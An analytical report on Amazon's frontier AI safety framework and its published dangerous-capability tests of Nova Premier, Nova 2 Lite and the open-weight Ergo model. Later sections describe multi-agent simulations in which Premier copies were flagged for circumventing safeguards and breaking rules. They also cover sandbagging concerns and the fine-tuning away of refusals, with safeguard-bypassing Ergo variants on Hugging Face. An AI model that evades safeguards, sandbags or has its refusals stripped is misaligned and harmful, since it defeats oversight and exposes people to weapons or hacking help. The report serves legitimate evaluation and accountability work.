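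The testing team reports any result above a threshold to the senior vice president for the model team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon's senior leadership reviews and approves the safeguards plan, then uses the safeguards evaluation when deciding whether to release the model. Results below the thresholds go through the ordinary launch review. Amazon also promised to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model.

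### Gaps in the Framework

The AI research threshold is so high that a model could do nearly all of a research team's work and remain below it, as long as people still had to do the rest. Amazon set no lower level that would trigger extra precautions. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in METR's comparison, has "High" and "Critical" levels, and it requires safeguards for models at the critical level even during development. Amazon says it will work with governments and outside experts to update its thresholds.

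The thresholds also restrict deployment, when a model that could automate AI research would matter first inside the company that built it. METR compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025 and listed Amazon's among the nine with conditions for halting deployment, but not among the eight with conditions for halting development. Amazon's rivals have since moved closer to its position. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

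The baseline for uplift can also move as public tools improve. A given model then adds less to them, so Amazon could one day release a model that would have crossed the threshold two years earlier. OpenAI's policy avoids this for biological and chemical weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. Amazon's choice makes some sense, because withholding a model does little good if people can easily get the same help elsewhere. But Amazon doesn't make clear whether other companies' models count as public tools. If they do, developers could make dangerous help steadily easier to get without any of their models crossing a threshold.

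The team that does the testing works for Amazon, and so do the three people who receive its warnings, one of whom is in charge of building the model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) also came from Amazon's own responsible AI group. Amazon told Stanford CRFM that it also pays ActiveFence, Innodata and the Gomes Group for red teaming, and the Gomes Group, Nemesys, Deloitte and METR to assess dangerous capabilities. Outside experts can catch errors that an internal team would miss. But the Framework doesn't require any outsider to agree before a release, and Amazon has not disclosed the terms of these contracts, such as whether the testers may publish their results without its permission.

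The Framework relies heavily on runtime filters, quick responses to incidents and preventing the theft of weights. These measures offer less protection for Ergo than for models whose weights Amazon keeps private, because users who download Ergo can run it without Amazon's filters, and Amazon cannot recall the copies. The remaining safeguards are the screening of training data and the model's own training, which Amazon says it designs to withstand malicious fine-tuning. The Framework sets no separate tests or thresholds for open-weight models, although they need stronger built-in safeguards than models that run only on Amazon's servers.

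Amazon promised to revisit the Framework at least once a year and update it "as necessary". No later version is known. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of company policies, gives dates of later updates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI but none for Amazon. Amazon may have kept its promise by reviewing the document and deciding to change nothing. But at least one passage needs changing, because it names the AGI SF Lab as an investment in safety research and Amazon closed the lab in July 2026. The lab was a weak example even before it closed, because its announced purpose was to build agents.

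### Legal duties

California and the European Union have turned some of these voluntary promises into law. California's SB 53 applies most strictly to "large frontier developers". Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) defines these as companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they must also publish a transparency report for each model they release.

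Amazon easily passes the revenue test, but outsiders cannot tell whether it passes the computing test because it does not disclose how much computing it uses for training. Training usually takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so Ergo, with 55 billion active parameters, would reach the limit of 10^26 operations after about 300 trillion tokens. That is an unusually large amount of data, so Ergo may fall below the limit, although later training by trial and error also counts toward the total. No SB 53 filing by Amazon has come to light, which could mean that the law's strictest duties do not apply to it or that the filing is hard to find.

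In Europe, a voluntary code of practice helps developers meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. The Nova 2 Lite card gives an address for complaints about Amazon's commitments under the code's copyright chapter, so Amazon has evidently accepted at least that part. The code's safety rules, as METR quotes them, call for "measurable" risk levels. Amazon's thresholds would be hard to measure as written, because the Framework puts no numbers on terms such as "material uplift" and "reliably".

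The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, partly so that copyright holders can exercise their rights. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade these summaries. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of them work, applies the method. In its earlier entry for Nova 2, the lab reported finding no summary. Amazon has since published one for Nova 2 Lite, last updated on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began.

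AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) gives the summary a C+ for both transparency and usefulness. Amazon did not list the large public datasets it used, and its descriptions were often too general. The section on user data scored only about 45% for transparency. According to the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, no model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft has a higher grade for usefulness. The lab lists the summary for Nova 2 Sonic, Amazon's speech model, as still missing.

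AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* is much vaguer about data. It covers all of the company's generative AI services and gives the size of their datasets as "thousands to trillions of data points".

### Outside ratings

The broadest audit of Amazon's openness is Stanford CRFM's transparency index of December 2025, which assessed Premier. Amazon met 39 of the index's 100 yes-or-no indicators. It did best on rules for users and advice for customers. It met only 3 of the 20 indicators on training data, and none of those on how much people use its models, who the main customers are and what benefits the models bring. It also disclosed no whistleblower protection policy, no procedure for reporting misuse of its models and no figures on how well its safeguards work. The lack of safeguard figures matters most for the Framework, because outsiders cannot judge how much protection the safeguards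 provide without results from before and after Amazon adds them.

The index measures disclosure, not safety. Amazon earned a point for stating that it does not coordinate its evaluations with any government body. It earned another for having a process for outsiders to report flaws, even though they must agree not to share their findings with anyone else. That condition may help Amazon fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, but it also keeps independent evidence about the models from the public.

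Amazon has no grade for its safety practices in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, which covers nine companies. The institute chose them mainly for having the most capable models on an April 2026 leaderboard, but also wanted each leading region represented. It does not explain why it left Amazon out, but the likely reason is the middling performance of Amazon's models. The institute also did not survey Amazon about whistleblowing, outside testing or its internal use of models.

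## The tests of Nova for dangerous capabilities

Amazon has published two reports assessing its models against the Framework's three thresholds. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) appeared in July 2025, and the report by Krishna and colleagues on Nova 2 Lite followed in January 2026. Amazon's responsible AI group wrote both reports and judged both models safe to release. The case for that verdict is much stronger for AI research than for weapons. Each verdict is a judgment, because Amazon did not specify what score would count as crossing a threshold.

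### Benchmarks in biology and chemistry

For the CBRN threshold, Amazon began with question sets built by outside researchers. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench test whether a model can find and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures, and the Virology Capabilities Test covers difficult problems from virology labs. The table gives the percentages Amazon reported. For Nova 2 Lite, they are the best results from its three reasoning settings.

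| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| BioLP-Bench | 10 to 11 | 23 | 24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15 | 30 | 29 |

Premier's gains over Pro on WMDP are probably too small to be reliable, though Amazon called them "modest but reliable". Premier led by 2 points in biology and 3 in chemistry. It would have needed leads of about 3 and 7 points, by the margin-of-error formula in the first Nova report, extended to the difference between two independent scores. Its gains on laboratory procedures are large enough to take seriously.

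Both Premier and Nova 2 Lite scored higher on the virology test than expert virologists, who average 22.1% even with internet access. Krishna and colleagues gave the experts' average but did not comment on the comparison. Laboratory work also takes materials and practical skill, so a high score does not mean that a model could coach a beginner through it. But with scores this high, Amazon could no longer settle the matter with question sets alone and needed tests involving people.

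### What experts found in Premier

Amazon had Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, examine Premier's answers on biology. Nemesys chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and related subjects, and left out any that appeared word for word in WMDP. Three experts scored each answer blind for accuracy, completeness and safety.

Premier refused 17% of the 120 prompts outright, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the remaining 78. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts it should definitely refuse. Amazon reports this as a miss rate of 61%, which implies that the experts had marked about 72 prompts this way in total. Premier therefore refused or deflected about 28 of the 72 prompts it should have refused (39%) and about 14 of the other 48 (29%), so its responses only loosely followed the experts' judgment.

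The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Their average risk score was 4.2, on a scale where lower is safer. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. Amazon concluded that Premier was safe for public release.

Both conclusions can be true, because the threshold requires a model to help a non-expert make and use a weapon reliably, and accurate but incomplete answers may fall well short of that. But Nemesys described its analysis as limited and exploratory, and "not sufficient" does not specify how much was missing.

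The exercise also could not measure uplift, because Krishna and colleagues report no comparison group. Premier's accurate answers might have saved a beginner months of work or only repeated what the beginner could find in an afternoon of searching.

Amazon also did not report whether its runtime filters were on during the exercise. If they were off, the filters might have blocked many of the 44 answers in the product that customers use; otherwise, those answers got past both the filters and the model's training.

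### The larger study of Nova 2 Lite

For Nova 2 Lite, Nemesys ran a far bigger study, with nearly 800 participants. The study found that the model remained below the overall CBRN threshold but provided "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain, where it improved the scientific and technical parts of attack planning. Amazon responded by extending its filters and monitoring for the relevant topics. This is the clearest known case of an outside test changing how Amazon protected a Nova model.

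Amazon published almost nothing else about the study. It did not give the size of the radiological uplift, its margin of error, the number of people in each group, their expertise or the tasks they attempted. It gave no figures for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Krishna and colleagues call the work an uplift study, so it presumably had a comparison group, but they do not describe one. They also report no test of whether the new filters removed the uplift.

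The word "overall" is puzzling because the Framework has a single CBRN threshold, which a model would cross by giving enough help with any one of the four kinds of weapon. Good results on three cannot offset a bad result on the fourth. Amazon states that Nova 2 Lite was below the risk threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but makes no separate statement about radiological ones. The verdict may well be right, since a better plan on paper is still far from a working weapon, but outsiders cannot check it without the figures.

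Amazon also wrote that the results for the other three kinds confirmed that its existing safety systems were effective. This suggests that the participants used Nova 2 Lite with its safeguards on. If so, the study measured what the model could do with safeguards, not its full capabilities, although the Framework calls for measuring both.

Nemesys's earlier exercise had not covered radiological weapons, so it could not have found the same problem in Premier. Amazon was still selling Premier but has not reported running the larger study on it.

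### Hacking

Cybench is a set of 40 security puzzles in which a model must recover a hidden piece of text from a practice system. Premier showed more knowledge of security than Nova Pro but was no better at solving the puzzles. Nova 2 Lite solved three more puzzles than Pro, a gain of 7.5 percentage points. The gain came in a guided mode, where smaller questions lead the model toward the solution, and mostly on puzzles rated easy or very easy.

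A difference of three puzzles could be luck. Amazon's explanation of Premier's failures makes these results less reassuring than they would normally be. On one puzzle, content filters stopped the model before it could finish. On several others, Krishna and colleagues thought the likely cause was "alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge", meaning that training had made the model hold back. If they are right, the score understates Premier's ability, and an attacker who got around that training might do better. If Premier could not solve the puzzles, the score is better evidence of safety, but less of that safety comes from its training. Amazon could have tested this by running the puzzles without filters on a version trained not to refuse.

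Amazon's own security staff also tried to get Premier to help write malicious software and find unknown flaws in open-source programs. They concluded that its guardrails worked. The tests again measured the safeguards more than the model's ability, and Amazon published no success rates.

The tests of Nova 2 Lite were more realistic. Testers connected it to practice networks on Hack The Box, a training platform for security specialists, and used private challenges to ensure it had not already seen the solutions. They ran the model alone, then gave it extra context where it had failed, and finally used it as an assistant to a person. Krishna and colleagues report only a marginal improvement in cloud security, within 10% of a human baseline. They do not say how many people or attempts that baseline came from.

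The section on hacking also describes the threshold in two ways. At the start, it defines the threshold as enabling a "non-expert" to find and exploit valuable flaws. The threshold Amazon actually set concerns a moderately skilled attacker, who needs less help, so a model could cross it while remaining below the one in that definition. This was probably careless wording, because the verdict at the end of the section refers to moderately skilled actors. Still, anyone who relied on the definition would think Amazon allowed its models more dangerous abilities than it does.

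### AI research

Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning tasks, to test whether the models could automate AI research. A model works alone on each task, editing code and running experiments with limited computing power. Amazon described individual attempts but published no overall score for either model.

In these attempts, the models could start a research task but often could not finish it. One task was to repair a language model with a damaged component. Premier worked out much of the damaged model's structure through trial and error, then submitted a repair that crashed when the scoring program loaded it. Nova 2 Lite copied in a replacement part of the wrong size and did not fix the mistake. Another task was to build and train a small language model using a restricted set of operations. Nova 2 Lite kept redesigning the model and never trained it. Nova 2 Lite did eventually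 find a valid way to speed up a training program.

METR, the testing nonprofit, reviewed Premier's attempts at six tasks and rescored them by hand. It found that every solution either did not work or was materially worse than the reference solution. It expected more runs to confirm the finding and doubted that better prompts or modest additional training would change it. Amazon's verdict is convincing here because the threshold requires a model to replace human researchers entirely, and the models were too far from it for small errors in the testing to matter.

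### Simulated teams

Amazon also tested how Premier behaved when several copies of it interacted. In each of 100 rounds, one AI system invented a scenario, and copies of Premier then cooperated or competed to reach a research goal with realistic software tools. Other models rated the copies' behavior on a scale from clearly unsafe to clearly safe. They checked for unsafe use of tools, attempts to get around safeguards and disregard for the rules of the simulation.

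| Share flagged for review | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 33% | 56% |
| Individual copies of the model | 17.4% | 32.2% |

The rise from 33 to 56 scenarios in 100 is too large to be due to chance. Krishna and colleagues attribute the rise to Premier's greater ability, which let the model behave in more complex ways that the judges could flag. They add that none of the behavior crossed a critical threshold. Automated judges can flag behavior wrongly, and Amazon did not publish how many of the flags it confirmed on review.

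But the thresholds are a poor test of this behavior, because they measure what a model can do, not how it acts. A model could break the rules in every scenario and still be unable to build a weapon or automate research. Amazon says the more capable model caused concern more often, but the Framework sets no limit on how often this can happen.

Amazon has published no results from such simulations for Nova 2 Lite, although Krishna and colleagues list multi-agent tests among their methods. This matters for Nova Act, which runs on a custom version of Nova 2 Lite. Amazon calls the Nova 2 Lite evaluation "indicative" of the custom version too. That is reasonable for the model's knowledge of biology, but the evaluation includes no test of how an agent behaves while working on websites.

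### What the outside reviewers could see

METR also read the logs of Premier's simulations for early signs of sabotage, deception or attempts to cheat the scoring, and found none. However, it noted that runtime filters had been active and recommended repeating some tests without them, partly to rule out sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. Filters can produce a similar result by blocking answers the model could give. Amazon has not reported repeating the tests.

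For Nova 2 Lite, METR wrote its own statement, which Amazon printed. METR concluded that the model did not cross the AI research threshold, "based primarily on evaluation results that Amazon shared with us". These were transcripts from RE-Bench and scores on standard benchmarks. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out that Amazon's testers had failed to bring out much of the model's ability, and to put an upper limit on how long Amazon could have used the model internally before releasing it. METR said that this increased its confidence in the results. It did not report running tests of its own. A review of Amazon's results can catch a misreading of the evidence, but it gives less protection against tests that Amazon ran badly or left out.

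In both reports, Amazon wrote that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release. But the findings it published from those reviewers cover only AI research, which METR reviewed, and CBRN weapons, which Nemesys reviewed. Amazon named no outside reviewer for the hacking tests.

### Release dates and missing models

Amazon released Premier in April 2025 and published its evaluation in July. Nova 2 Lite came out in December 2025, a month before its report. In the Framework, Amazon promised to publish evaluation information "in connection with" a launch but set no deadline, so the delays do not clearly break the promise. However, customers were using both models before outsiders could read the full reports.

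Nova 2 Lite was also the small model of its generation. Krishna and colleagues explain that it was the one Amazon had made generally available, and promise reports on other Nova models as they become available. No report on the stronger Nova 2 Pro appears to have been published.

### Ergo

No published safety tests of Ergo have come to light.

The verdicts on Nova cannot replace test results for Ergo. Ergo is a different model, built for programming, and both the hacking threshold and the AI research threshold depend heavily on that skill. Amazon also judged the two Nova models safe with their filters and monitoring in place, and its only reported response to the radiological finding was to add more of both. Someone who downloads Ergo from Hugging Face, the model-sharing site where Amazon published the weights, can run it without filters. The relevant test for that use is of the model alone,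 preferably including a version that testers have retrained to stop refusing.

Such retraining is realistic. Amazon promotes Ergo partly as a model that customers can adapt with their own data, which also lets other people train away its refusals. The licence forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German article published the day after the release. By then, versions altered to bypass these safeguards were already circulating on Hugging Face. KIberblick did not report how well they worked or whether they gave dangerous answers.

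The smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-center processors, depending on their type. A home computer cannot run it, but a company or a well-funded group could rent the hardware.
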